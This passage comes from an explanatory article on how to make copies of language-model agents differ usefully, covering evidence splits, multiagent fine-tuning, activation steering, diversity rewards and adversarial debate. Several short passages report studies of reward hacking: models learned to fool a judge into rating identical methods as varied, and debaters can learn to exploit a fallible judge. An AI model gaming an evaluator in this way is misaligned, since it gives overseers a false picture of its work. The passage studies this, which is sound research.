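| Different documents; arguments only | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |

On the betting-market questions, hiding the forecasts produced all of the improvement, and then splitting the documents added almost nothing. On FutureX, the improvement came from the split instead. Li, Tao and colleagues call the split the main source of the gains, but the second row makes that hard to accept for the betting-market questions. The split did no harm on either set, and the copies read about 20% less text than in the standard debate. Forecasting every question at the overall rate of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.1782 and 0.2290, and only the split panel beat that on both sets.

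Giving the copies different documents made them disagree reliably, unlike raising the temperature. Even at temperature zero, the copies kept 72% of their usual first-round disagreement. But the exact split didn't affect accuracy. Forecasts were about equally good with 30% and 70% of the documents shared, although the formula gives error correlations of 0.16 and 0.84 for those splits. This may be because the copies passed on the documents they cited, so they all ended up reading much the same things.

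### Separate searches, tools and work histories

Copies can also collect their own evidence. In one of Siboni and colleagues' tests, 32 copies searched a collection of paragraphs, so a fact could end up with one copy, several or none. Forwarding missing facts scored 19 to 32 points higher than sending ordinary messages. This shows that forwarding works when copies find their own evidence, but it doesn't show that 32 searches find more than one careful search.

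Over a longer run, copies with the same instructions can become specialists. Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt, a shared forum and a virtual machine each, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and learned to look for particular kinds of flaw. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21, and only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. But the 45 agents used about four times as many tokens, and about half of the flaws they found were in code that the independent agents weren't assigned. Within the assigned code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

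Agents with a shared starting point can still make identical choices. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop".

A copy's work history can justify its prior, while a random prior has no evidence behind it. Suppose one copy has handled ten outages of a website, and an expired security certificate caused eight of them. When the site fails again, that copy should suspect the certificate, but a copy that has worked only on databases could reasonably suspect something else. The first copy's memory should keep all ten cases, because if it keeps only the lesson "check certificates first", the other copy can't tell how many outages the advice is based on or whether it applies to this website.

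Qian's advice to give agents different tools and environments fits this reasoning, but little direct evidence shows that memories built up over weeks make debates more accurate. Imel and colleagues, for example, tested a single record of one discussion rather than a separate memory for each agent.

### What a split can hide

Dividing the evidence makes each copy worse on its own and makes the group depend on discussion. In the pump example, the two copies would have reached the wrong answer if they had voted without talking, while a single copy with both logs would have got it right.

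Splitting the evidence can also separate facts that matter only in combination, like the river level and the dam. If a program sends each document at random to one of three copies, two such documents reach the same copy only a third of the time. Otherwise no copy sees the connection, and the two copies that hold the documents may not think either is worth citing. Giving each document to two of the three copies ensures that at least one copy has both documents in any pair, because each document is missing from only one copy. But each copy then reads two thirds of the material, which makes their mistakes more alike than if they shared no documents.

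Overlap also helps with unreliable sources. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that false reports from one key agent can stop a group from reconstructing the facts. Other agents can't contradict a false report if none of them has seen the evidence. Anthropic tested models as a listener that relied on four scouts with overlapping information, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

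### Choosing the split without choosing the views

A person or program has to decide which copy reads which documents, and that decision can introduce a hidden bias toward one view. For example, a folder might hold 30 documents about limiting rent increases, of which 18 support a limit and 12 oppose it.

If each copy receives ten documents at random, it gets six supporting documents and four opposing ones on average. In about 35% of deals, one of the three copies receives mostly opposing documents. So a dissenter sometimes appears without anyone having written its position, but less often when the folder is more one-sided. In many other deals, all three copies lean the same way, as they would if each had read the whole folder.

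Dividing the evidence by source produces disagreement more reliably. If one copy gets all the documents from the landlords' association and another gets all those from the tenants' union, they will probably reach opposite conclusions. Each copy can quote its documents, but the designer has nearly assigned them the roles of landlord and tenant. The three-way division also gives each source one vote, whether it supplied two documents or twenty.

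Dividing the documents by topic keeps related facts together. One copy might read about evictions, another about new construction and a third about repairs. Each can then notice connections between facts that a random split would separate, and none has to speak for an interest group. But the designer has to list the topics and can leave one out, just as with personas. A program could group the documents by similarity instead, so the designer wouldn't need a list, but this wouldn't add documents that the folder lacks.

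The only direct comparison so far is between two fairly even-handed methods. On the betting-market questions, Li, Tao and colleagues scored 0.1665 with a fully random split and 0.1647 when they shared the most relevant documents and divided up the rest, a difference too small to matter. A random split with some overlap is a sensible default when each document can be understood on its own, and a division by topic makes more sense when documents have to be read together. If no documents have been collected yet, you can roll dice to choose where each copy starts its search, as in the earlier rent example. Each copy then brings back evidence that nobody selected for it.

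## Training copies to differ

Training can build a difference into the model itself, so that it appears without being requested. A copy that is only told to differ can ignore the instruction, or play a role without changing its judgment. Agents with different weights are no longer strictly copies, but they start as copies, and most of these methods change them only slightly. In one experiment, debates among separately trained agents were about three points more accurate than debates among copies of one trained model, though the gain depended on training some of the agents as critics. Random changes to the weights added little to what an ordinary vote achieves. Rewarding variety has had some success, but models can learn to fake variety.

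### Average error minus spread

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied groups of networks that estimate a number and average their estimates. If y is the true value, fᵢ is one member's guess and f̄ is the group's average guess, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

When a group's answer is the average of its members' guesses, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from the group's answer. If the members' average squared error stays the same, the group therefore becomes more accurate as their guesses spread out. Suppose the truth is 10 and two members guess 8 and 12. Each is off by 2, so the average squared error is 4. Each is 2 away from the group's answer of 10, so the spread is also 4 and the group's error is zero. If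 both guess 12, the average squared error is still 4, but the spread is zero, so the group's squared error is 4.

Spreading guesses apart can also make the group less accurate. Guesses of 12 and 16 are as far apart as 8 and 12, but if the true value is 10, their average squared error is 20 and the group's squared error is 16. A designer who doesn't know the true value can measure the spread but can't tell the useful pair from the harmful one.

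The formula works for forecasts and other numbers that agents can average. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) points out that no such simple rule holds when agents choose between categories, and that a group can then do worse than its average member. Suppose two of three agents answer A and one answers B, so the majority vote is A. The vote does better than the average agent if A is right, because only two-thirds of the agents chose A, but worse if B is right, because a third of them chose B. The agents disagree by the same amount in either case. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the decomposition to other measures of error, but finds that when answers are scored as right or wrong, the effect of diversity depends on how the right answers are distributed.

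In 1999 Liu and Yao proposed negative correlation learning, which *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) describes as an objective with an explicit term for diversity. Leaving out constant factors, each network tries to minimize

(fᵢ − y)² − λ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The second term rewards a network for moving away from the group's average. At λ = 0, the networks train independently. At λ = 1, their average loss equals the group's squared error. *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* helps explain this by connecting the method to Krogh and Vedelsby's formula. If the correct answer is 10, a pair guessing 8 and 12 has zero loss at λ = 1, but so does a pair guessing −90 and 110. A smaller λ also penalizes individual errors, so at λ = 0.5 the first pair's average loss is 2 and the second pair's is 5,000.

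Nobody has to decide which network guesses high and which guesses low. But the penalty can't separate two identical networks. If both guess 12, both are at the average, so training pushes them towards 10 in the same way. They need to start with some other difference, such as in their initial weights or training data.

### Generators and critics

Language models write text that a program can't usefully average, so researchers have mostly varied what each agent trains on. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, started with six copies of one model, three as generators and three as critics. They trained the agents on 500 questions without using the right answers:

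1. Each generator answers the question.
2. Each critic reads a summary of other agents' answers and writes a new one.
3. The program takes the majority vote among the critics as the right answer.
4. Each generator trains on its own answers that matched the vote. Each critic trains on its own debates that ended in the winning answer, with a fixed share in which the first answer had been different.

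The critics therefore practice both keeping a good answer and correcting a bad one. All six agents start with the same weights, so the first differences between agents in the same role come from random sampling. Training then reinforces whatever each agent happened to do when it agreed with the majority.

Subramaniam and colleagues compared this with training a single model on the debates' winning answers and then having copies of it debate. They also tried training separate generators without critics. The scores on 500 competition maths problems, after one round of training, were:

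| Model | Debate without training | Debate after training one model | Separate generators, no critics | Separate generators and critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7% | 56.8% | 50.8% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3 | 53.4% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 19.2% | 19.0% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.6% | 52.4% | 50.5% | 57.4% |

Each score has a standard error of about two points, so some of these gaps could be luck. But across four models and three tests, the full method beat the single trained model in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 2.8 points.

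The version without critics scored below the single trained model in eight of the twelve comparisons, so giving each generator its own data apparently didn't help by itself. The critics may have helped because they differed from one another, or because they had practiced correcting answers. The paper's comparisons don't include a version with one shared generator and one shared critic, which would separate these explanations.

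The advantage of separate training grew over further rounds. Separately trained copies of Phi-3 rose from 58.8% to 66.0% over five rounds, and copies of Mistral from 22.5% to 28.2%. The single trained model stopped improving after one round and then got worse as its answers became more alike. Raising its temperature to 2 didn't close the gap.

Mistral's improvement is a bit puzzling because its debates reached the right answer on only about 18% of the test problems, so the vote it learned from was probably wrong on most of the training problems too. Some of the gain may have come from more consistent reasoning or clearer final answers, which it could learn without correct labels.

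### How chance becomes specialization

Subramaniam and colleagues offer a simple model of how the agents come to differ. Each agent has a skill score for each of three topics, and the scores add up to 1. In every round, the agent trains on the questions it got right, so its best topic supplies the most training data. The model represents this by multiplying each score S by 1 + S, then rescaling the three scores to add up to 1.

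Suppose chance gives one agent scores of 36%, 32% and 32% on three topics. Its best score rises to 42% after five rounds and 62% after ten. Another agent may start with a tiny advantage in a different topic and specialize in that one, without anyone having chosen either specialty.

The model also assumes that an agent improves at one topic only by getting worse at the others, so the agents' average ability stays the same. But on any given question, one agent may be an expert and the other two nearly useless, so the expert's answer could lose a simple majority vote.

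Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, gave critics a more direct reason to differ from the generators. They trained three generators and three critics from one small model, with a separate set of 7,500 maths problems for each agent in a role. A critic's training signal is

2 × (1 if the critic is right, 0 if it is wrong − the share of generators that were right) + a small adjustment for length

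If only one generator in three is right, a critic that answers correctly gets 1.33 before the adjustment. If all three generators are right, a critic that agrees with them gets zero, and one that switches to a wrong answer gets −2. The critic therefore gets much more for correcting a wrong consensus than for repeating a right one.

MADA-RL raised average accuracy on five maths tests from 39.9% to 41.9%. Two other versions of the same model, given ordinary training on much larger datasets, reached 43.1% and 44.3%. MADA-RL's result is reasonable given that it trained far fewer parameters, but a designer with enough data would have got higher accuracy by training one model the ordinary way.

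### Separate texts for separate outlooks

Pulici and colleagues split one collection of maths problems at random, so their agents practised on different problems but would hardly differ in outlook. A designer who wanted agents with different views on rent control could train one on housing economics, another on tenants' court cases and a third on the records of building firms. Each agent's training would then also shape its answers to questions the designer had not anticipated.

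This kind of training can also add knowledge. The earlier limit on what copies can contribute applies when they share one set of weights. If each agent is trained on different texts, the group can learn facts that the original model lacked. Those facts would be easier to check if the texts were in the agents' prompts instead, because an agent can quote a document in its prompt but may be unable to cite the source of a figure it learned in training.

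The choice of training texts determines much of each copy's outlook, as it does when a designer divides documents by source. Copies trained on equal amounts of text may still differ in ability, because one collection may be more accurate or more relevant to the questions. No one seems to have compared debates among copies trained on different texts with debates among copies that were all trained on the full set.

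### Random starts and nearby weights

Before language models, researchers often got variety by training several networks from different random starting weights. Even with the same data and goal, the networks could learn different solutions and make different mistakes. Training a large language model from scratch for each debater would be far too expensive, so debaters nearly always start from one pre-trained model.

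Copies trained from the same starting weights stay close to each other. Fine-tuning usually takes small steps, and preference training adds a penalty for moving far from the original model. A different random seed changes the order of the examples or the answers the model samples during training, but not what it learned in pre-training. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning needs to change very little, including a paper in which training only 13 parameters taught a model mathematical reasoning.

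Gan and Isola found that random changes can improve a model too. Their program makes up to 5,000 altered copies of the original model, each by adding a small random number to every weight, and tests each copy on a set of example questions. The best 50 then vote on new questions. Useful changes were more common in larger models, at least up to the 32 billion parameters they tested. Most of the altered copies were specialists, and changes that helped with one task tended to hurt others.

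Some of the improvement was only in formatting. With a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method reached 86.7% on school maths. Of the gain, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems it had got wrong. Gan and Isola point out that ordinary reinforcement learning also gets a large part of its gain from formatting.

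Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then got much the same results without changing any weights. They gave each copy a random but permanent preference for some tokens over others. If ε is the random number a copy draws for a token, and σ sets the strength, the token's probability is proportional to

p(token) × exp(σε)

If σε is 0.7, for example, the copy is twice as inclined to write that token as it would otherwise be, in every answer. The program always takes the most likely token after this adjustment, so the fixed preferences are the only source of variety. As before, it tests many copies on example questions and keeps the best 50 for the vote. Dufour and colleagues compared both methods with a vote among 50 ordinary answers from OLMo-3-7B:

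| Test | One answer | Vote, ordinary answers | Vote, altered weights | Vote, token preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles (Countdown) | 66.6% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 63.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0% | 49.8% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Coding (MBPP) | 64.3% | 74.4% | 76.1% | 73.2% |
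| Stories (ROCStories) | 65.2% | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.8% |
| Chemical reactions (USPTO) | 28.6% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 42.7% |

On average, the ordinary vote achieved nearly nine tenths of the gain that altering the weights did, and it needed no example questions with known answers. Choosing the best versions in advance mattered more for weaker models, whose ordinary answers were often too unreliable for a vote.

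The selected specialists don't always do well on new questions, either. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers made 300 random changes at each of several strengths and kept the 20 versions that scored highest on one set of school maths questions. On average, only about a fifth of those 20 beat the original model on new questions. For six of the 18 models tested, the search found no version that did.

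These methods change the copies in random directions, and testing filters out those that have become much worse. But a debate needs agents that can give different reasons. A fixed preference for certain tokens shapes an agent's answers across many questions, as a worldview does, but the agent has no argument for it that a peer could assess. So far these methods have been useful for voting, though they improve little on an ordinary vote.

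### Steering the activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. Activation steering changes the activations as the model writes by adding a chosen set of numbers, called a steering vector. The weights stay the same, so the agents are still copies.

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), the vectors come from pairs of opposite instructions. To make one for planning, researchers ask the model to respond like a strategic planner, then tell it not to plan or outline. They average the activations under each instruction and subtract:

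v = average activation when planning − average activation when not planning

The program then adds αv to the activations at each token, where α sets the strength. The copy no longer needs a persona in its prompt, but somebody still has to choose the trait. Steering can affect the quality of the work. In one example, steering a model towards an "arbiter" persona made it stop reasoning once it had committed to a solution.

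*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) applies such vectors to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Each vector is the model's activations in a role minus its activations as the default assistant, so adding it moves the model away from its usual manner. According to the paper's subtitle, these ready-made vectors rival ones built specifically to reduce sycophancy. A debater that agrees less readily might hold on to its answer for longer, whether the answer is good or bad. The experiment measured agreement with users, not with other agents.

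Other methods don't need a designer to choose the trait. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) runs several copies at once and pushes their activations apart at every token. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025) likewise computes a separate vector for each copy from the current state of all the copies. Neither method distinguishes useful differences from useless ones. Two sets of activations could be far apart because the copies are using different approaches, or because one is writing equations and the other prose.

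*Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) describes a better way to choose directions. The method groups a model's past attempts into clusters and, within each cluster, subtracts the average activation of wrong attempts from that of right ones. During training, different attempts at a problem get different vectors, and some get none. Each vector points towards a feature associated with past success, which nobody has to name. The method needs past attempts marked right or wrong, so it suits maths better than questions about policy.

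### Rewards for varied answers

Reinforcement learning can reduce variety even among a model's correct answers. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured this variety in three ways on six maths tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it was lower on all three measures on every test.

This narrowing can make many attempts less useful even as a single attempt improves. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that when k is large, such as 512, trained models can have a lower pass@k than the model they started from. The narrowing also spreads to problems the model hasn't solved, so the model tries fewer different answers where it most needs to explore.

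In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more credit to right answers that use an unusual method. In their example, two attempts to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 count as the same method if both use the quadratic formula, even if one shows more steps. Factoring the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 counts as a different method.

For each training problem, the model makes eight attempts, and a larger model from the same family groups them by method. The training signal for an attempt is

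(1 / f^α) × (r − μ) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, μ and s are the average and standard deviation of all eight rewards, f is the number of attempts that used the same method, and α sets how much rarity matters.

Suppose six attempts solve the equation with the formula, one solves it by factoring, and one draws a graph and gets it wrong. Without the adjustment, each right answer gets a signal of about 0.38. At α = 1, the factoring answer keeps its 0.38, but each formula answer gets a sixth of that, about 0.06, so the six together get as much as the factoring answer. This comes close to the competition that Sutskever suggested to Patel, because attempts that use the same approach share the credit.

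As a side effect, the formula penalizes wrong answers more heavily when their method is rare. The wrong answer here gets the full penalty of about −2.65, but if it had used the quadratic formula, the program would have divided its penalty by seven. An unusual method that fails on its first few tries may therefore disappear quickly, even if it could have become useful with practice.

Hu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-qualifier problems, averaging pass@k over every k up to 256. The original model scored 30.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score to 27.3%, while training with the new reward raised it to 33.5%. On a set of very hard maths questions, the new reward only restored the original model's score of 29.1%. Dividing by f also makes the updates smaller, which may itself prevent some of the narrowing, but smaller updates can't fully explain why the model trained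 with the new reward beat the original on the olympiad problems.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested a similar reward, which failed. The researchers trained models to produce correct answers that a Qwen judge rated as different, then had a GPT model judge the answers too. The Qwen judge found more variety than the GPT judge did in every model trained on its rewards, but less in models without that training. The trained models had apparently learned to make the same methods look different to the Qwen judge. Hu and colleagues' gain in pass@k is harder to fake because it depends on solving more problems.

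A program can check some kinds of variety more directly. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) rewards models for using neglected strategies on optimization problems. A model could earn this reward by mislabeling an ordinary exact solver as a heuristic search, so the program first checks the label against the code. This works when strategies leave clear traces, such as a solver's name, but an argument about housing policy has no equivalent marker to check.

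### A number for each strategy

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, trained a single model to behave differently depending on a number in its prompt. The prompt begins with a label such as "Strategy 3", but nobody writes a description of what strategy 3 is. During training, the program rewards the model for correct answers and for text that is typical of its assigned number. For each token, the second reward is

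log [p(token | question, number) / average p(token | question) over all numbers]

Suppose there are five strategies, and strategy 3 gives the next token a 50% chance while each of the others gives it 10%. The average is 18%, so the token's reward under strategy 3 is about 1.5 bits. If all five gave it the same chance, the reward would be zero. Training therefore ties each strategy number to a reproducible way of answering, and the strategies become more different.

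On school maths, Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.4 points in pass@k and 9.1 points in the accuracy of its most common answer, while the accuracy of a single attempt stayed about the same. The copies' errors became less alike without an obvious loss of ability, which is what a group of copies needs. Llama 3.1 8B also gained about 3 points in pass@k, but a third model, which had already learned to reason from a larger model, got worse.

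The agents remain copies with the same weights, and the designer doesn't choose their strategies. Training seems essential, because an ID number can make copies differ only if the model has learned to respond differently to different numbers. When Subramaniam and colleagues gave debating agents ID labels in their prompts, accuracy was 50.8%, about the same as the 51.6% of ordinary debate.

The reward doesn't guarantee different reasoning. Strategy 3 could earn part of it by starting every answer with the same phrase. The gain in voting suggests that Qwen learned something more useful, but the researchers tested the method on maths and arithmetic puzzles, where a program can check the answers. On a question without a known answer, the copies might become easy to tell apart and still agree on the substance.

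### Paying copies to win

A contest makes copies differ by giving them opposite goals. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes an adversarial debate in which a judge's verdict determines each agent's reward. If the winner's reward is 1 and the loser's is −1, neither can gain by agreeing with the other. The agents can have identical weights, because the difference comes from which one the judge rewards.

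Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes an early test with images of handwritten digits. Two models saw a picture of a 5, and one argued that it was a 5 and the other that it was a 6. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a weaker model that couldn't see the picture. After six rounds, the judge was right 89% of the time, compared with 59% when it saw random pixels. The honest model could point to the parts of the image that made the other's claim hard to defend.

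Two identical copies have equal ability in a debate, but the judge's accuracy depends on whether the truth is easier to defend. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) therefore uses identical copies to measure whether it is. Each copy wins half the time over many debates in which they swap sides. If the judge picks the right answer in 70% of those debates, the copy defending the truth wins 70% of the time, and its advantage comes from the side it defends.

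Copies usually argue sides set by the rules or the researchers, since they would often pick the same side if they chose freely. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also forbids its debaters to concede, even if they come to think they are wrong. The judge can't treat the debaters' disagreement as evidence, any more than a devil's advocate's objections.

Training can make the debaters more useful to a judge. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2024 Julian Michael's group at New York University trained models to win debates, which helped non-expert judges recognize the truth more often. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a strong model on verdicts from a fixed, weaker judge. According to its title, this reduced reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the job well, for instance by fooling the judge. In training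 on games or maths problems, a program can check the result, but a debate judge can be wrong and the model can learn to exploit that.

Training a model to argue both sides of many questions makes it a better advocate, but it doesn't necessarily make the model believe the side it argues. Two copies asked for their own answers will probably give the same one. The judge has to decide the debate, because the debaters' votes would either just reflect their assigned sides or, if they voted for what they believed, mostly duplicate each other.

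Shared beliefs can still give one copy an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that a model argues better for an answer it already believes. This helps the judge when the belief is right. When it is wrong, both copies share the mistake, and the copy assigned the correct answer has to defend an answer it doesn't believe against a more persuasive opponent. Opposed rewards give that copy an incentive to look for the missing evidence, but they don't ensure that it can find it.

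## Why disagreement fades during debate and how to preserve it

Copies that open a debate with different answers often agree after a single exchange, and much of that agreement doesn't come from persuasion. In controlled tests, many agents changed their answers when a prompt only asked them to look again. Others switched after seeing their peers' answers but not the reasoning behind them. Several methods preserve more of the disagreement, but they beat a simple vote by at most a few points.

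### A right answer outvoted

*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B debating an arithmetic problem. Two copies start with the wrong answer, 117, and the third starts with the correct answer, 124. In an ordinary debate, 117 keeps its majority and becomes the group's answer.

The copy that answered 124 faces two equally able peers that agree with each other. It might drop its answer because it makes a mistake when redoing the sum, because it takes being outnumbered as a sign that it is wrong, or because it finds its peers' working convincing. Only the last would be persuasion by argument. Switching because it is outnumbered is conformity, which means moving towards the peers' answer because they hold it, regardless of their arguments.

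Conformity can be sensible. Suppose three agents answer a question with two options, each with a 60% chance of being right and with independent errors. When they split two to one, the pair is right 60% of the time, so the third agent should switch if it knows nothing else. But copies of one model often make the same mistake, which makes the pair's agreement weaker evidence.

### Reconsidering, conforming and being persuaded

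Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on 1,040 that the researchers could follow up. Each copy then answered those questions again under three conditions, starting from its original answer each time: it saw nothing from its peers, only their answers, or their answers and reasoning.

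In 37% of the 5,200 cases, the agent changed its answer without any information from its peers. In 29% of the remaining cases, it switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers. In another 487 cases, it switched to a peer's answer only when it could also read the reasoning.

| Least information that produced a change | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
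| A request to reconsider | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The last row comes closest to persuasion by argument, and those changes did slightly more harm than good. Reading the reasoning still helped individual copies a little overall, with 45.9% accuracy on the disputed questions versus 42.2% when they reconsidered alone. But the majority vote was 77.35% accurate over all 4,900 questions in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 group answers, made 107 correct ones wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

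In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) found a similar pattern when judges running on seven different models decided whether pieces of code were correct. On the 291 pieces that all seven managed to judge in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96% moved towards the displayed majority.

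Shu then repeated the second round with less information. Unanimity rose 92% as much as before when judges saw only their peers' verdicts, and 80% as much when they saw nothing from their peers. When they saw random verdicts with made-up justifications, it rose 69% as much. It's odd that seven different models converged so much without contact, and the experiment doesn't explain why. The 291 pieces of code were also easier than average, because judges more often gave unreadable verdicts on contested code.

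Before the debate, at least one judge dissented on about two thirds of the panel's mistakes. By the third exchange, every wrong verdict was unanimous, so a person could no longer use disagreement to find doubtful cases. Shu recommends running any outside check, such as a test of the code, before the judges see one another's verdicts.

An agent that gives way may not have changed its mind. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents that yielded to a majority still represented the premise of their original answer in their activations. This held in all four models when the researchers hid or removed the agent's earlier answer. It doesn't prove that the agents still believed the premise, since a model can represent a claim it has rejected, but it is a reason not to count every agent that switches as persuaded. When the earlier answer was hidden, the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that yielded rose from 8%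 to 89%, so a debate prompt should probably show each agent what it said before.

### Why similar agents settle on one view

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain the pull of the majority with a model of how an agent reads its peers. The agent infers an underlying idea, or concept, from everything in its prompt and then writes a response that fits. If x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the responses from the last round, the weight it gives to a concept θ is proportional to

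P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ)

Each response a copy reads multiplies the weight it gives to the concepts that fit that response. Suppose the copy that answered 124 starts with odds of 2:1 in favor of its method, and each response is three times as likely under the method that produced it as under the other. After the copy reads two responses for 117 and its own for 124, the odds are 2 × 3/9, or 2:3, and its confidence has dropped from 67% to 40%. With six copies split four to two, its confidence drops to 18%, although the majority is still two-thirds of the copies.

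Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the most likely concept falls to zero. They also prove that the debate's expected accuracy falls as more agents share the same misconception.

The formula treats each response as new evidence, as Choi and colleagues' martingale model does. It also has no step in which an agent checks an argument and finds a mistake, so it describes conformity and would poorly describe agents that can check one another's work.

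Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, measured what this kind of pressure can cost. Three copies of a model voted on their first answers, then debated for two rounds and voted again:

| Model | Common sense: before, after | MMLU: before, after | School maths: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6%, 74.8% | 81.4%, 82.2% | 94.0%, 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0%, 58.6% | 61.6%, 57.8% | 87.6%, 84.2% |
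| Mistral 7B | 44.4%, 39.4% | 33.6%, 24.4% | 43.6%, 46.4% |

Debate hardly affected the strongest model and mostly hurt the other two. Each figure has a standard error of one to four points, so some of the smaller drops may be noise. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. Telling agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't reduce these changes, and in many cases increased them.

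A majority also protects right answers. In the logic puzzles in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time with every model. Results varied much more between models when the majority was wrong.

Estornell and Liu propose three changes to what agents read between rounds:

1. Diversity pruning keeps a fixed number of responses, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible.
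2. Quality pruning keeps the responses closest in meaning to the question.
3. Misconception refutation asks a model to list the errors in a response, refute them and write a corrected version with as few changes as possible.

Both kinds of pruning use embeddings to measure closeness. Researchers gave agents 11 responses, most of them planted to give the same answer. Cutting these to five varied responses made the agents less likely to repeat the majority's answer.

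With six copies and ten rounds, the three changes together beat ordinary debate in 13 of 16 comparisons, and the average gain over all 16 was 3.8 points. GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU, for example, rose from 74% to 79%. But Estornell and Liu don't compare this with a vote on the first answers, and some of the changes hurt results when used alone. Quality pruning can also keep a wrong answer because its wording is close to the question's. Refutation corrects responses before the other agents read them, which could raise accuracy without preserving any disagreement.

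### Different roles, similar results

*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving agents roles in their prompts protects them from this pull. Five copies of Qwen3-8B each wrote a response and revised it over two rounds, and a judge running on the same model picked one. The tasks covered scientific ideas, argumentative essays, practical problem-solving and general creative writing. Copies with domain personas, such as a scientist or a lawyer, began more varied than identical copies but then lost variety at about the same rate.

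Creative-MAD changes both each copy's role and what it reads. Cognitive Lens Assignment gives each copy a way of thinking: logical analysis, emotional reasoning, critical examination, analogy or practical evaluation. The prompt repeats this lens in every round. Embedding-based Peer Selection then shows each copy only the two of the other four responses that are furthest in meaning from its own.

Used alone, the lenses gave copies a varied start and slowed the loss of variety. Peer selection alone left them with a less varied start, because it has no effect on the first responses, but it slowed the loss even more. The combination kept the most variety. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the results were:

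| Procedure | Quality (out of 100) | Variety among five final outputs (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 69.8 | 1.96 |
| Best of five, no debate | 71.2 | 1.96 |
| Debate, identical copies | 77.8 | 1.91 |
| Debate, domain personas | 78.1 | 2.01 |
| Creative-MAD | 77.8 | 2.41 |

Variety here means the Vendi score of the final outputs from five separate debates on the same request. All three forms of debate improved quality by about seven points over choosing among five first drafts, but they also used three times as many drafts. People who compared Creative-MAD with ordinary debate on 40 requests found Creative-MAD's outputs more varied on 35 of them and most often judged the quality equal.

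Choosing distant peers produced only part of the benefit. When each copy read two random peers instead, variety on the science ideas fell from 3.04 to 2.88, still well above the 2.47 of ordinary debate. The rest of the benefit must come from the lenses and from reading fewer responses. Quality dropped noticeably when each copy read only one peer.

Variety between debates doesn't always require variety inside each debate, though Nguyen and colleagues argue that it does. Five groups could each agree completely on a different story. The experiment also doesn't show that the method would help on questions with a right answer, where keeping a different view is useful only if the view is right or exposes a mistake.

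### Writing alone before talking

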